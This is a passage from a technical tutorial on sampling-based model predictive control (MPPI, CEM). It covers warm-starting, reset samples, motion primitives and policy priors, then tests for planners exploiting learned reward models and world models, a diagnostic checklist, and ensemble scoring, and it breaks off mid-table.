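The theory compares the learner with the best decision in each round. At each step, the difference is the cost of the shifted plan minus the cost of the best plan from the same state, both computed in the model. In the cart example, this difference is zero for the 1 kg cart and 0.29 for the loaded one. The dynamic regret is the sum of these differences over all steps.

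A standard algorithm for such problems, dynamic mirror descent, repeats two operations:

θₜ = argmin over θ of γ⟨gₜ, θ⟩ + D(θ‖θ̃ₜ)

θ̃ₜ₊₁ = Φ(θₜ)

Here θ̃ₜ describes the distribution around the shifted plan, gₜ is the gradient of the cost at θ̃ₜ, and D measures the distance from θ̃ₜ, for example by a KL divergence. The step size γ sets how far the plan moves, and Φ is the shift. For normal distributions with a suitable KL divergence, the first line reduces to the smoothed update that some CEM planners use, except that γ weights the new average instead of the old mean. With γ = 1, exponential weights give MPPI and equal weights on the elites give CEM. Wagener and colleagues found that they could improve existing planners by tuning settings that the usual formulations hide, such as the step size. A step size of 0.5 moves the mean half as far as a step size of 1, which cuts the divergence of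 the step to a quarter.

The theory also indicates when shifting should work. *Dynamical Models and Tracking Regret in Online Convex Programming* (2013) introduced the algorithm and bounds its regret by a sum that grows as the best decisions depart from the assumed shift. For a planner, the departure is the distance between the new best plan and the shifted old one. It is zero for the 1 kg cart and 0.45 N for the loaded one. A gust of wind or a newly detected obstacle also adds to the sum.

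The bound assumes convex costs, which planning problems rarely have. Wagener and colleagues also warn that low regret does not imply good control, because the regret depends on the horizon and the model. A planner that finds the best-scoring plan under its model at every step has zero regret, even if the model overrates those plans and the machine performs badly.

### How the shifted plan fails

Starting from the previous plan can keep a car on the wrong side of an obstacle. Suppose the car plans to pass on the right, but passing on the left now has a lower predicted cost. Switching would take a steering change that averages two standard deviations over ten steps. With independent noise, about one candidate in eight billion steers that far. At 1,200 candidates per step and 40 steps per second, the planner would draw one about every two days. Colored noise makes such candidates less rare.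 The planner also can't switch gradually if the plans in between hit the obstacle. When it is stuck this way, its predicted cost stays well above what a search from another starting plan finds in the same state.

The plan is a list of actions that don't adjust to the state. Gandhi, Vlahov and colleagues point out in *Robust Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2021) that sampling around it assumes the new state is close to the old one. If a bump throws a car sideways, the candidates sampled around the old steering commands may all leave the track. When the penalty for leaving the track is large compared with λ, nearly all the weight then goes to the candidate that spends the fewest steps outside, and the effective sample size drops to about one.

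Williams and colleagues found that a constant penalty for leaving the track worked in simulation with a perfect model but failed on the real car. They made the penalty decay over the horizon as 10,000 · 0.9ᵗ, to about 150 one second ahead and 2.4 at the end, so that candidates that leave the track only at the very end still contribute to the average. In one run with a speed target of 8.5 m/s, the car hit a bump and slowed to 1.84 m/s before it recovered. A shifted plan can therefore still change drastically when the candidates provide enough information.

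**Jitter between two plans.** Williams and colleagues observed that the planner can switch back and forth between solutions when most candidates get a weight of zero. The first action then alternates between two values while the predicted cost hardly changes. With ordinary sampling noise, by contrast, the actions scatter around a single value. Smoothing reduces that scatter but does not stop the switching. A higher α or a smaller step size suppresses the switching by keeping each plan closer to the previous one. Both changes also make it harder to leave a plan on the wrong side of an obstacle, so no value of either setting fixes both problems.

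Two or three extra rollouts per step help tell these failures apart. The planner can simulate the shifted plan, zero control and any other available plan without noise, and log their costs. If the shifted plan regularly has a higher cost than one of the others, it is a bad plan to sample around.

### Reset samples and a simulated twin

The safeguard that takes the least computation is to draw a small share of candidates that ignore the old plan. Williams and colleagues draw less than one percent of their candidates around zero control, which is fewer than 12 out of 1,200. If a disturbance ruins the shifted plan, the planner can restart from these candidates. Williams and colleagues give this reason for the reset samples but don't compare results with and without them. They use the letter α both for this share and for the pull toward the old plan, so the two are easy to confuse when copying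 their settings.

They add that reset samples leave the estimate unbiased as long as the planner applies the proper weights, but those weights can make the samples ineffective. If the base distribution follows the old plan, the weighting lowers the log of a reset sample's weight by an average of the KL divergence between the reset and base distributions. For the plan with half a second of hard steering, that is 160, so at λ = 12.5 a typical reset sample needs a cost about 2,000 units lower than the other candidates before it matters. A crash penalty may be that large, but the gain from a slightly better route is not. Without the correction, the planner can switch plans more easily, but it no longer estimates the distribution described in MPPI's theory.

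Gandhi and colleagues protect the sampling center instead. Their planner simulates an undisturbed nominal car, samples around that car's plan and uses a feedback controller to steer the real car back toward it. An earlier version, Tube-MPPI, leaves the feedback controller out of its rollouts. It failed in simulation when the car slid across the track boundary onto another segment of the track. The cost there was low enough for the planner to reset the nominal car to the real car's position, which removed the protection. The newer version, RMPPI, includes the feedback in its rollouts and places the nominal state as close to the real one as it can without the free energy exceeding a threshold.

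In simulation, with a model that predicted the simulator poorly, Gandhi and colleagues gave each controller the highest target speed it could handle without consistently rolling over. This was 9 m/s for RMPPI and 7 m/s for the others, and RMPPI's average lap took 29.1 seconds compared with 30.2 for plain MPPI. On the real car, where every controller had a target of 9 m/s, RMPPI's lap times were no better (31.1 seconds compared with 30.7) because it took a longer line, though its average speed was higher. Each controller drove only about 15 laps, and on the real car RMPPI also used a different cost function. The nominal and real states coincide most of the time, so lap times are a poor measure of how RMPPI handles the rare moments when they differ, which it was designed for.

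### Adding motion primitives

A motion primitive is a precomputed sequence of actions for a standard maneuver, such as a sharp turn or a climb. *MP-MPPI* (Mathisen, Vaaler and colleagues, 2026) adds 27 of them to the 1,024 noisy candidates for a simulated quadcopter. Each primitive comes from solving for the best way to fly toward one of 27 points on a grid with 5 m spacing. At run time, the planner simulates these sequences from the current state and weights them like any other candidate.

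The planner's thrust noise has a standard deviation of only 1 N, while the quadcopter needs about 12 N to hover and can produce almost 37 N. Full thrust is therefore about 25 standard deviations from hovering, so noisy candidates can reach it only over many steps. In one test, the quadcopter flew at 10 m/s or more toward a wall that the planner detected only 5 m away. The planner with primitives found a path that avoided the wall, but plain MPPI did not.

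Mathisen and colleagues also flew each planner 100 times, for five seconds at a time, through fields of 300 randomly placed pillars. Plain MPPI covered 48.0 m on average (standard deviation 18.0 m), and the version with primitives covered 66.6 m (standard deviation 12.6 m). Over 100 runs, that gap is too large to be due to chance. Plain MPPI collided once and the version with primitives never did, but these counts are too small to separate the planners. Plain MPPI had no reset samples in this comparison, so we can't tell whether the primitives helped because they are good maneuvers or merely because they do not depend on the old plan.

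The planner does not correct the weights for the primitives' different origin, so the primitives bias the average. Mathisen and colleagues warn that too many primitives can lower performance, because the average then includes more mediocre maneuvers, and that the mix needs careful tuning.

### Samples from a learned policy

A trained policy, a network that maps the current state to actions, can also suggest a plan. The simplest approach is to center all the candidates on the policy's plan at every step. *ProxPI* (Im, Lim and Lee, 2026) calls this "warm-start", although it discards the previous plan, and shows that it fails when the policy does not suit the task, even with unlimited candidates.

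A planner that restarts from the policy's plan at each step loses its earlier corrections. For the cart at λ = 2, each update leaves up to 81 percent of the error. A planner that carries its plan over therefore has at most 1.5 percent of the initial error left after 20 updates, while one that restarts each time can remain at 81 percent of the policy's error. With a finite number of candidates, a badly placed center also adds sampling error.

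Im and colleagues therefore keep sampling around the shifted plan and add a penalty to the cost, w·‖V − U_p‖², where V is the candidate, U_p the policy's plan and w a weight. In MPPI, this is equivalent to multiplying the target distribution by a normal distribution around the policy's plan with variance λ/(2w). In a test with a wheeled robot, that normal distribution had a standard deviation of 0.16, close to the 0.15 of the sampling noise. The penalty also leaves a permanent bias. If the task cost has curvature h in some direction, the plan keeps a fraction 2w/(h + 2w) of the policy's error, which is 9 percent when 2w is a tenth of h.

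They tested several ways of using a policy on five simulated robots. In each case the policy's own motion could not complete the task, because an obstacle blocked the route or the robot had to do something it had never practiced. Scores run from 0 for no progress to 1 for a goal reached and held, averaged over 50 runs:

| Task | Previous plan only | Policy's plan only | Half of the candidates around each | ProxPI |
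|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, new obstacle | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.973 | 0.989 |
| Planar arm, new obstacle | 0.984 | 0.000 | 0.979 | 0.983 |
| Seven-joint arm, new obstacle | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.931 | 0.953 |
| Four-legged robot, rearing up | 0.759 | 0.000 | 0.894 | 0.895 |
| Humanoid, squatting | 0.950 | 0.000 | 0.920 | 0.952 |

Centering all candidates halfway between the two plans scored at most 0.02 on any task. A CEM variant drew half its candidates from the policy but executed the single best candidate and narrowed its spread. It scored only 0.40, 0.38 and 0.66 on the three larger robots. The planner that sampled only around the policy's plan still performed poorly with larger budgets, and wider noise helped it only on the planar arm, at extreme settings.

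The effective sample size was not a reliable sign of the failure. Im and colleagues mixed a good reference plan with the unsuitable policy's plan in varying proportions. On the planar arm, sampling around the mixture failed in all 50 runs once the policy's share reached 30 percent, but the effective sample size stayed above a quarter of the candidates up to a share of 70 percent. Comparing the plans directly was more informative. At a 30 percent share, the mixed plan had a higher cost than the shifted one at 71 percent of the steps on the arm and 94 percent on the wheeled robot.

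One experiment on a real seven-joint arm used a policy trained to reach a single target and then moved the target. ProxPI reached the new position within about six seconds, while the planner centered on the policy stayed near the old one.

These results are stronger evidence for keeping candidates around the shifted plan than for the penalty itself. ProxPI clearly beat plain MPPI only on the four-legged robot, and there, sampling half the candidates around each plan did equally well with 128 candidates. With eight candidates, ProxPI beat that mixture by 0.24, because the mixture drew four of its eight candidates around a useless plan. ProxPI also degrades and eventually fails if the weight w is too large, and this happened at smaller weights on the seven-joint arm than on the two simpler robots.

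The tests also provide little evidence of how much a good policy adds. On two tasks that suited the policy, all seven ways of using it scored between 0.985 and 0.994, but Im and colleagues did not list plain MPPI for comparison. The policy is most likely to help when the machine has time for only a few dozen rollouts.

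## Testing whether the planner exploits its model or its scorer

Raising the selection pressure helps only as long as the score tracks the true return. A high score can come from a good plan or an overrated one, so a test for exploitation has to execute the plans and compare the outcomes with the predictions.

### The optimizer's curse in numbers

Suppose the true returns of random candidate plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same mean and standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the plan chosen from 100 candidates has an expected score of 3.55. Half of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between plans and half from errors, so a plan's true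 return is on average half its score. The chosen plan's true return therefore averages 1.77.

Decision analysts call this shortfall the optimizer's curse. Here, a random candidate's score is right on average, but selection creates a bias because the top-scoring candidates tend to be those with favorable errors.

If a planner picks the highest-scoring of 100 plans, whose true returns follow a standard normal distribution and whose scores add independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the chosen plan's true return is on average 1/(1 + σ²) of its score. At σ = 2, the chosen plan scores 5.61 on average but returns 1.12. A perfect scorer would have found a plan worth 2.51 on average.

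The planner should still search in this example. Increasing the number of candidates from ten to 1,000 raises the chosen plan's score from 2.18 to 4.58 and its true return from 1.09 to 2.29. The gap between score and return more than doubles, but so does the return, so a widening gap doesn't by itself show that the extra search does harm.

### A few badly overrated plans

Models and scorers usually have much larger errors in some regions than in others, especially regions with little training data. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 crashes the machine and has a true return of −3, but the scorer gives it 8. All other candidates are as before.

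| Candidates | Chance of drawing a crashing plan | Score, noise only | True return, noise only | Score, with crashing plans | True return, with crashing plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.23 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.97 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.74 | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 5.45 | 2.72 | 8.00 | −3.00 |

Sampling more candidates keeps improving the true return when the errors in the scores are plain noise. But if a few plans are badly overrated, the true return rises at first and then collapses as candidates are added, while the score keeps rising.

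Held-out accuracy, the usual check on a scorer, would not reveal the difference. It is the percentage of set-aside pairs of examples that the scorer ranks correctly. In the noise-only case, the scorer ranks 75 percent of random pairs correctly. The crashing plans appear in only 0.2 percent of random pairs, so they lower the accuracy by about 0.15 percentage points.

### Planning against rewards learned from people

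Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how a sampling-based planner affects the reliability of a scorer learned from human preferences. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it.) To train the scorer, people compare pairs of short recordings and pick the better one. A network then learns a reward for each time step, so that the recording with the higher total is more likely to be the one people picked.

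The planner was MPPI, which sampled 256 candidates of 20 steps around the plan of a cloned policy, a network trained to copy the behavior in the recorded data. All rollouts ran in the true simulator, so model error could not cause failures. Bakshi and Bose varied the temperature from 3 ("gentle" search) to 0.01 ("hard" search). For comparison, they ran the cloned policy without a planner, the planner with equal weight on all candidates, and the planner with the true reward as a perfect scorer.

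They used these tasks and labels:

- **Two running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper.** The scorers learned from 2,000 pairs that crowd workers had labeled. The workers' choices agreed with the true ranking on 73 percent of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64 percent for Hopper.
- **A robot arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window.** A program with deliberate noise labeled up to 2,000 pairs per task and agreed with the true ranking on 86 to 88 percent of them.
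- **Human labels for the drawer and the plate.** Bakshi and Bose labeled 300 pairs at a time without knowing which recording was better. When they made a choice, it was right about 97 percent of the time. They called 13 to 18 percent of the pairs ties.

The table gives the average true return over 10 or 20 runs:

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Equal weights | Learned scorer, λ = 3 | Learned scorer, λ = 0.01 | Perfect scorer, λ = 0.01 |
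|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 233 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 418 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 852 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 852 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 1,051 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With a learned scorer, hard search did worse than gentle search in every row. The worst result, 216 for the drawer with human labels, was 76 percent below the cloned policy's. The drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. The scorers' held-out accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 across the settings.

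Scoring with the true reward shows how much of the loss comes from the planner itself. With it, hard search beat the cloned policy everywhere except on Hopper, where the robot fell over in most runs. A fall after the 20-step horizon does not affect the score, so even a perfect scorer can't prevent it. Bakshi and Bose's Hopper result is therefore partly due to the horizon. On HalfCheetah, the drop from 480 to 262 is far larger than the standard errors. It is less certain that hard search ended up below the cloned policy it started from, because that policy's average has a standard error of 114.

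More synthetic labels helped hard search on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 labels, it scored 948 on the drawer, compared with 899 for gentle search. On the plate, it scored 319, less than with 500 labels.

### Why the most accurate scorer failed

The scorer trained on 300 human labels for the drawer had the best held-out accuracy, 0.97, but was the worst to plan against. Bakshi and Bose traced the failure to the 55 pairs the person could not tell apart. When they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 of these pairs at random gave the same result. But when they kept only the pairs the person had decided, still ordered by true return, the drawer never opened.

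In the recorded episode, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. Held-out accuracy on decided pairs mostly measures whether the scorer can separate clearly good behavior from clearly bad. The planner depends on a harder task, ordering close pairs, because its candidates are all variations on one plan.

Bakshi and Bose then checked how well the scorers ranked the planner's own candidates. They took states from the cloned policy's episodes, drew 256 candidates in each, and computed the correlation ρ between learned and true return. The drawer scorer with 500 labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its correlation on the candidates was only 0.07. The Hopper scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 per time step on its labeled data, but reached 0.66 on the candidates.

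The correlation determines how much a little selection gains. When the weights have a small KL divergence from equal weights, the average true return of the selected plans rises by about

ρ · σ_J · √(2·KL),

where σ_J is the standard deviation of the candidates' true returns. The square root is the shift in score, in standard deviations, that the divergence pays for, and ρ is the share of it that carries over to the true return. At half a nat, a perfect scorer gains one standard deviation, but a scorer with a correlation of 0.07 gains only 0.07. The formula matched the measured slope to within 6 percent in 11 of 13 settings.

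Search helps only if this gain exceeds the loss from sampling noise. Randomly disturbing the cloned plan lowered true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations on most tasks, and the learned scorers recovered only part of that. On the window-opening task, the noise lowered return by only 0.33 standard deviations, and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0. Search helped on this task at every label count, with hard search raising true return from 295 to between 375 and 392. Most of the states in this task were outside the labeled data even without search, so reaching such states does not by itself make a scorer exploitable.

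### Where harder search starts to hurt

Bakshi and Bose also give an exact condition for the turning point. Lowering λ shifts weight toward plans with above-average scores. This raises the weighted average true return if true return and score have a positive covariance under the current weights, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. For a lower λ to help, the scorer must therefore correctly rank the plans that already have most of the weight, and correlation among random candidates is not enough.

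In the example with crashing plans, MPPI with unlimited candidates reaches the turning point at λ = 2, where the crashing plans have only 4 percent of the weight. At λ = 1, they have 52 percent, and the average true return has fallen from 0.36 to −1.09. With plain noise, the covariance stays positive at every temperature, so there is no turning point.

Within each task, the true return fell close to a single curve when plotted against the square root of the KL divergence between the candidate weights and equal weights. The return peaked at a divergence of about 1.4 nats for HalfCheetah and 1.0 nat for Hopper; the largest possible divergence with 256 candidates is 5.5 nats. As divergence increased, the return fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks and rose throughout on the window task. For the drawer, the initial slope became positive at around 1,200 labels.

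Bakshi and Bose distinguish two kinds of failure by running the scorer on the episode that the robot actually went through. With synthetic labels for the drawer, hard search raised that score while the true return fell, which they take as a sign that the planner had reached states that the scorer overrates. With the plate and with human labels, the score fell too. The plans scored well when the planner chose them, but the good scores did not last through replanning, which resembles the optimizer's curse repeated at every step. They present both explanations as interpretations and do not claim to have proved them.

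### Does the result depend on MPPI or the simulator?

Three further tests suggest that the planner does not exploit its model or its scorer. In the first, a scorer chose among N noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action, with no planning ahead. A single noisy copy scored 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. When the scorer was trained on 500 synthetic pairs, its choice from 16 copies scored 530 and 375, respectively. On the plate task, even choosing from four copies did worse than using a single one. With 2,000 training pairs, the scorer's choice beat a single copy at every N.

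The second test replaced the simulator with a learned model made of five networks. With the perfect scorer, hard search still improved on the cloned policy (688 for HalfCheetah, 1,013 for the drawer). With the learned scorer, hard search did worse than gentle search on both HalfCheetah (255 compared with 377) and the drawer (650 compared with 842). In the third test, a scorer that saw only camera images had about the same held-out accuracy as the ordinary scorer, 0.87, but hard search opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

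A CEM planner exploited the scorers even more on the arm tasks. It was the strongest planner in the study with the true reward, but with the scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels, it scored 68 on the plate and never succeeded. This version added a bonus for uncertain plans, but the planner still collapsed without the bonus and with a matched number of rollouts.

All the tasks are simulated, the scorers are small networks, and most settings have ten runs. The two researchers provided the human labels for the arm. On the drawer and the plate, the cloned policy was already close to the perfect scorer's result, so a planner had much more to lose than to gain. It is less clear whether hard search is equally risky when the starting policy is poor. HalfCheetah, the one task with a lot of room for improvement, gained slightly from gentle search.

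### Executing the plan after every round

A planner can exploit its model in the same way. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies this problem in planners that use world models to reach a goal image. It compares the problem to adversarial examples, which are images optimized until a classifier confidently gives the wrong label.

The test runs one search with its usual budget and executes the current plan from the starting state after every round. If the plan from some round solves the problem but the final plan does not, the search has replaced a good plan with one that scores better under the model. The adversarial rate is the share of problems lost this way among those solved by the plan from at least one round.

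In the clearest case, an agent had to get through a door in a wall. The world model was DINO-WM, which predicts the features that a pretrained image network would extract from the next camera image. CEM drew 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds and kept the best 30. Over 148 problems, success peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds and fell to 39 percent after 30. Extending the search to 60 rounds lowered it to 28 percent. The predicted cost fell throughout, while the true cost reached its minimum early and then rose.

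Tian and colleagues applied the test to 13 combinations. LeWM is the world model from Maes and colleagues, and JEPA-WM is a third published model.

| Task | Planner | World model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reaching with an arm | CEM | LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
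| Moving a cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Moving a cube | CEM | LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Pushing a block | CEM | LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| Changing rooms | CEM | LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| Changing rooms | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| Pushing a block | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| Pushing a block | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| Point in a maze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

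Seven combinations lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 percent.

The adversarial rate overstates the harm because it counts every problem that was solved in any of the search's 30 rounds but not in the last. Some plans succeed by luck in one round and fail in the next, even if the search does no damage. CEM solved 76 percent of the cube problems in at least one round, but its best single round solved 68 percent and its final plans solved 64 percent. Stopping at the best round would thus have recovered about 4 points, not the 12 that the adversarial rate counts. On the wall task, stopping at the best round would have recovered 17 points, so the loss there is much larger than the effect of luck.

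The strongest evidence comes from comparing candidates within a round. On the wall task, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from the same round and measured what share of the predicted cost difference between two candidates appeared in their true costs. That share averaged 85 percent in round 10 and 44 percent in round 20, so by round 20 more than half of the predicted difference CEM selected on was model error.

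This severe case has an unusual cause, an error in the published training data for the wall task. In the images, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned a mixture of both and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. Its validation loss, the prediction error on data kept out of training, looked normal. After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, CEM's success rose from 39 to 82 percent, and the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 percent. The test is useful for finding defects like this, but the wall results are weak evidence of how often world models without such defects have the same problem. However, the problem also appears in the cube and arm tasks, where Tian and colleagues report no labeling error.

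Replanning can hide these effects. In the standard evaluation of the wall task, each search stops after 10 rounds, just before the plans get worse, and the agent may plan again. Its success rate after the second plan was 88 percent.

### Signals that do not warn

Tian and colleagues found no reliable way to detect bad plans before execution. For problems that CEM had already solved, they tested whether a score could separate later plans that still worked from those that had turned bad. They report the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

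The predicted cost reached 0.51 on the wall task and 0.55 on the cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example, a common measure of novelty, reached 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. The planner has optimized the predicted states to resemble the goal, so they look like ordinary data whether the plan works or not. Scores based on the actions did slightly better on the wall task, reaching up to 0.63, because many bad plans there used larger actions than the training data.

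Limiting the actions to the range of the training data removed only some of the bad plans. The adversarial rate fell from 52 to 37 percent on the wall task and stayed at 16 percent on the cube task, where success dropped from 64 to 61 percent. Most bad plans for the cube consist of ordinary actions in a sequence whose outcome the model predicts wrongly.

The finalists' scores are also a poor guide. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) steered a four-legged robot through a maze with a planner that improves plans by following the derivatives of a world model. They executed plans from 720 saved states. The first 10 improvement steps lowered the true distance to the goal from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 steps it was 23.4. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between predicted and true distance nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

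They then took eight plans per state from different sources, executed each from the same simulator state and compared the model's ranking with the real one. For actions recorded in the training data, the rank correlation was 0.41. For plans from eight separate searches, it was −0.03, and the model's top-ranked plan was the best of the eight 12 percent of the time, no better than chance.

The low correlation among finalists is partly an effect of selection, which occurs with any imperfect scorer. If all the finalists have nearly the same score, the remaining differences in true return are mostly ones the scorer doesn't capture. In the example with plain noise, the search works well, yet the true returns of plans with equal scores still have a standard deviation of 0.71. A correlation near zero among finalists shows that further selection is pointless, but the stalled true distance is better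 evidence that the search had begun to exploit the model.

### When more search helps, or changes little

The other evidence is more mixed. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, changed only one search per episode, which is a cleaner design than comparing whole runs. A simulated agent had to push a block into position, and a small network adjusted its plan. Chen replayed the first ten commands, gave the next search 4, 8 or 12 updates, and gave every later search 8. The agent succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with 4 updates, 8 with 8 updates and 7 with 12. The extra updates never turned a failure into a success.

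The sample is too small to show how often this happens. The 16 cases come from eight scenes with two models each, and both changes occurred in the same scene. With one of the models, the search selected a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7 after four updates and succeeded. After eight updates, it selected one with a predicted cost of 10.3 and failed. Chen can't say whether the model, the distance measure or a later decision was responsible.

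*World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026) distinguishes two ways a search can fail. In a ranking error, the model ranks worse plans above better ones. In a search error, the model would score a better plan higher, but the search never finds that plan. More computation can reduce only search error.

One experiment tested the effect of ranking errors by running CEM for four rounds on two simulated robots and changing only the first round. One version of the search used the 32 candidates that the model ranked best, and the other used the 32 that were best in the simulator. The model did all the later ranking in both versions. The version that started with the simulator's best candidates ended with a lower true cost in all 12 combinations of task and random seed. Measured against the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of true cost in the first batch,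 the average improvement was a third for one robot and three quarters for the other. An early ranking error therefore steers all later rounds toward worse plans. The models in this test ranked pairs of candidates hardly better than chance, so a better model would probably gain less from starting with the simulator's best candidates.

They then reduced the search error by using the model's derivatives to improve the eight best candidates in each round. They compared this planner with a CEM planner that used the same amount of computation to draw extra samples. The comparison covered 52 trained models for 32 simulated tasks. Ten of the models were chosen in advance because the refinement had found much better plans according to the model. On those ten, where CEM scored between 490 and 930, the refinement raised the true return by 67.8 points on average (95 percent interval 32 to 104). On the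 other 42, the average change was 0.2 points.

Stronger optimization against the model improved the predicted cost on 51 of the 52 models, but it often made no difference to true performance and sometimes helped a lot. Nine of the ten models with large predicted gains are for a simulated humanoid or dog, where a plan has 63 or 114 numbers and CEM leaves more room for improvement. A few models did worse with refinement, including one for a hopping robot that lost 41 points, with a standard error of 24. The predicted gain did not reliably indicate the true gain, as it failed to predict the ranking of true gains on 24 new models.

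In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) compared planners on two tasks in which a simulated robot drives to a goal among hazards. Younger increased the number of candidates per round for MPPI and CEM from 512 to 65,536. On the first task, this raised MPPI's return from 0.87 to 1.15. CEM's return stayed about the same (0.98 and 0.94), but its share of episodes with a collision rose from 18 to 26 percent. On the second task, both returns rose by about 0.1 and the collisions hardly changed.

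Younger also measured how much each planner's predicted return exceeded its actual return. With a horizon of 10 steps, the excess was between 2.05 and 2.19 for all planners, including one that uses the model's derivatives to solve a series of simplified problems. Such a uniform excess is fairly harmless because an error shared by all candidates does not change their ranking. Most of it probably comes from the model's estimate of what happens after the horizon, which is trained to favor the better outcomes in the data.

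This measurement leaves out the steps just before a collision, where exploitation would matter most. Younger used only steps that came at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, and an episode ends at its first collision. About two thirds of the collisions happened within the first 300 steps, so most of the failed episodes contribute nothing to the comparison.

### A checklist

The following tests need a simulator or a machine that can safely repeat a maneuver. They are ordered by how much they reveal for the effort.

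1. **Sweep the selection pressure.** Extend the closed-loop sweep for choosing n to the temperature and the number of rounds, and let it run from no selection at all (the base policy alone, and equal weights) to well beyond the planned setting. Record the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights each time. Use at least 20 runs per setting. If the true return peaks before the planned setting, the planner is selecting too hard.

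2. **Compare the predicted and the true result of the same plan.** Save the simulator state, execute the chosen plan to the end of the horizon without replanning, and log both numbers. A constant gap does not matter for choosing plans. If the gap grows while the true result still improves, the cause may be plain noise, and the search is still worth its computing time. If the predicted result improves and the true one gets worse, the planner is exploiting an error.

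3. **Replace the learned parts one at a time.** Plan with the true reward and the learned model, then with the learned reward and the simulator. If the planner still does worse under harder search with both replaced, as on Hopper, the horizon or the sampling noise is at fault, and a better scorer won't help.

4. **Execute the plan after every round.** About 50 problems are enough for a first look. Report the success rate for each round alongside the adversarial rate, and choose the number of rounds on problems that you do not use for the final evaluation. To see how much of the adversarial rate is luck, run the search again with a new random seed. When Liu and colleagues ran their baseline three times on the same 50 maze tasks, it solved 72 percent on average, but 92 percent at least once.

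5. **Measure the scorer's correlation on the planner's own candidates.** Draw a full batch in each of several dozen states, execute every candidate and correlate the scores with the true returns. Use states from the base policy and also states that hard search visits, since the scorers of Bakshi and Bose usually ranked worse there. If only comparisons of pairs are available, let c be the share of pairs that the scorer orders correctly. For roughly normal returns, the correlation is sin(π(c − ½)), so a correlation of 0.07 corresponds to 52 percent of pairs. A hundred pairs give c with a standard error of five points, which is too coarse to tell a useless scorer from a weak one. A thousand pairs reduce it to 1.6.

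6. **Do not rely on held-out accuracy, validation loss or novelty scores.** They can reveal a bad model, but a good value does not clear the planner. The drawer scorer with a held-out accuracy of 0.97 failed in every run at low temperatures, the wall model had a normal validation loss, and the novelty scores were close to guessing. Additional labels, ensembles and penalties for uncertain plans should go through the same sweep, because a remedy can work at one level of selection pressure and fail at a higher one.

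## Scoring candidates with caution

A planner that exploits errors in its model or scorer can keep the same selection rule but lower the scores of plans whose predictions are doubtful. Most methods measure this doubt by comparing several models' predictions for the same plan, while a newer one compares the plan with the states predicted for it. Neither approach corrects the underlying error, which requires new training data.

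### Rolling each candidate through several models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a planner whose approach later work followed. Its model is an ensemble of five neural networks. Each network is trained on its own random resample of the recorded data, which repeats some transitions and leaves out about 37 percent of them. The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful and different ones where data are scarce, so their disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. Each network also predicts a variance to represent aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the system itself.

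To score a candidate, PETS makes several copies of the current state, called particles, and uses the networks to simulate each one over the horizon. A particle can keep one network for the whole rollout or draw a new one at every step. The score is the average return over the particles, and CEM selects its elites as usual. Suppose each network's predictions are off by its own constant amount at every step. Over 25 steps, a particle that keeps its network accumulates 25 times the one-step error, while redrawing lets the errors partly cancel, leaving about five times. Each particle should therefore keep its network if the planner is meant to measure disagreement between networks.

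On a simulated running robot, PETS matched two standard methods that learn no model while using 8 and 125 times less experience. However, it isn't cautious, because it scores each plan only by the average across its networks and can still choose a plan that one network predicts will fail.

### A penalty that changes the winner

Suppose a car approaches a bend and the planner uses five networks to compare three plans. The fifth network predicts that the tires will slip under hard braking.

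| Plan | Predicted returns | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
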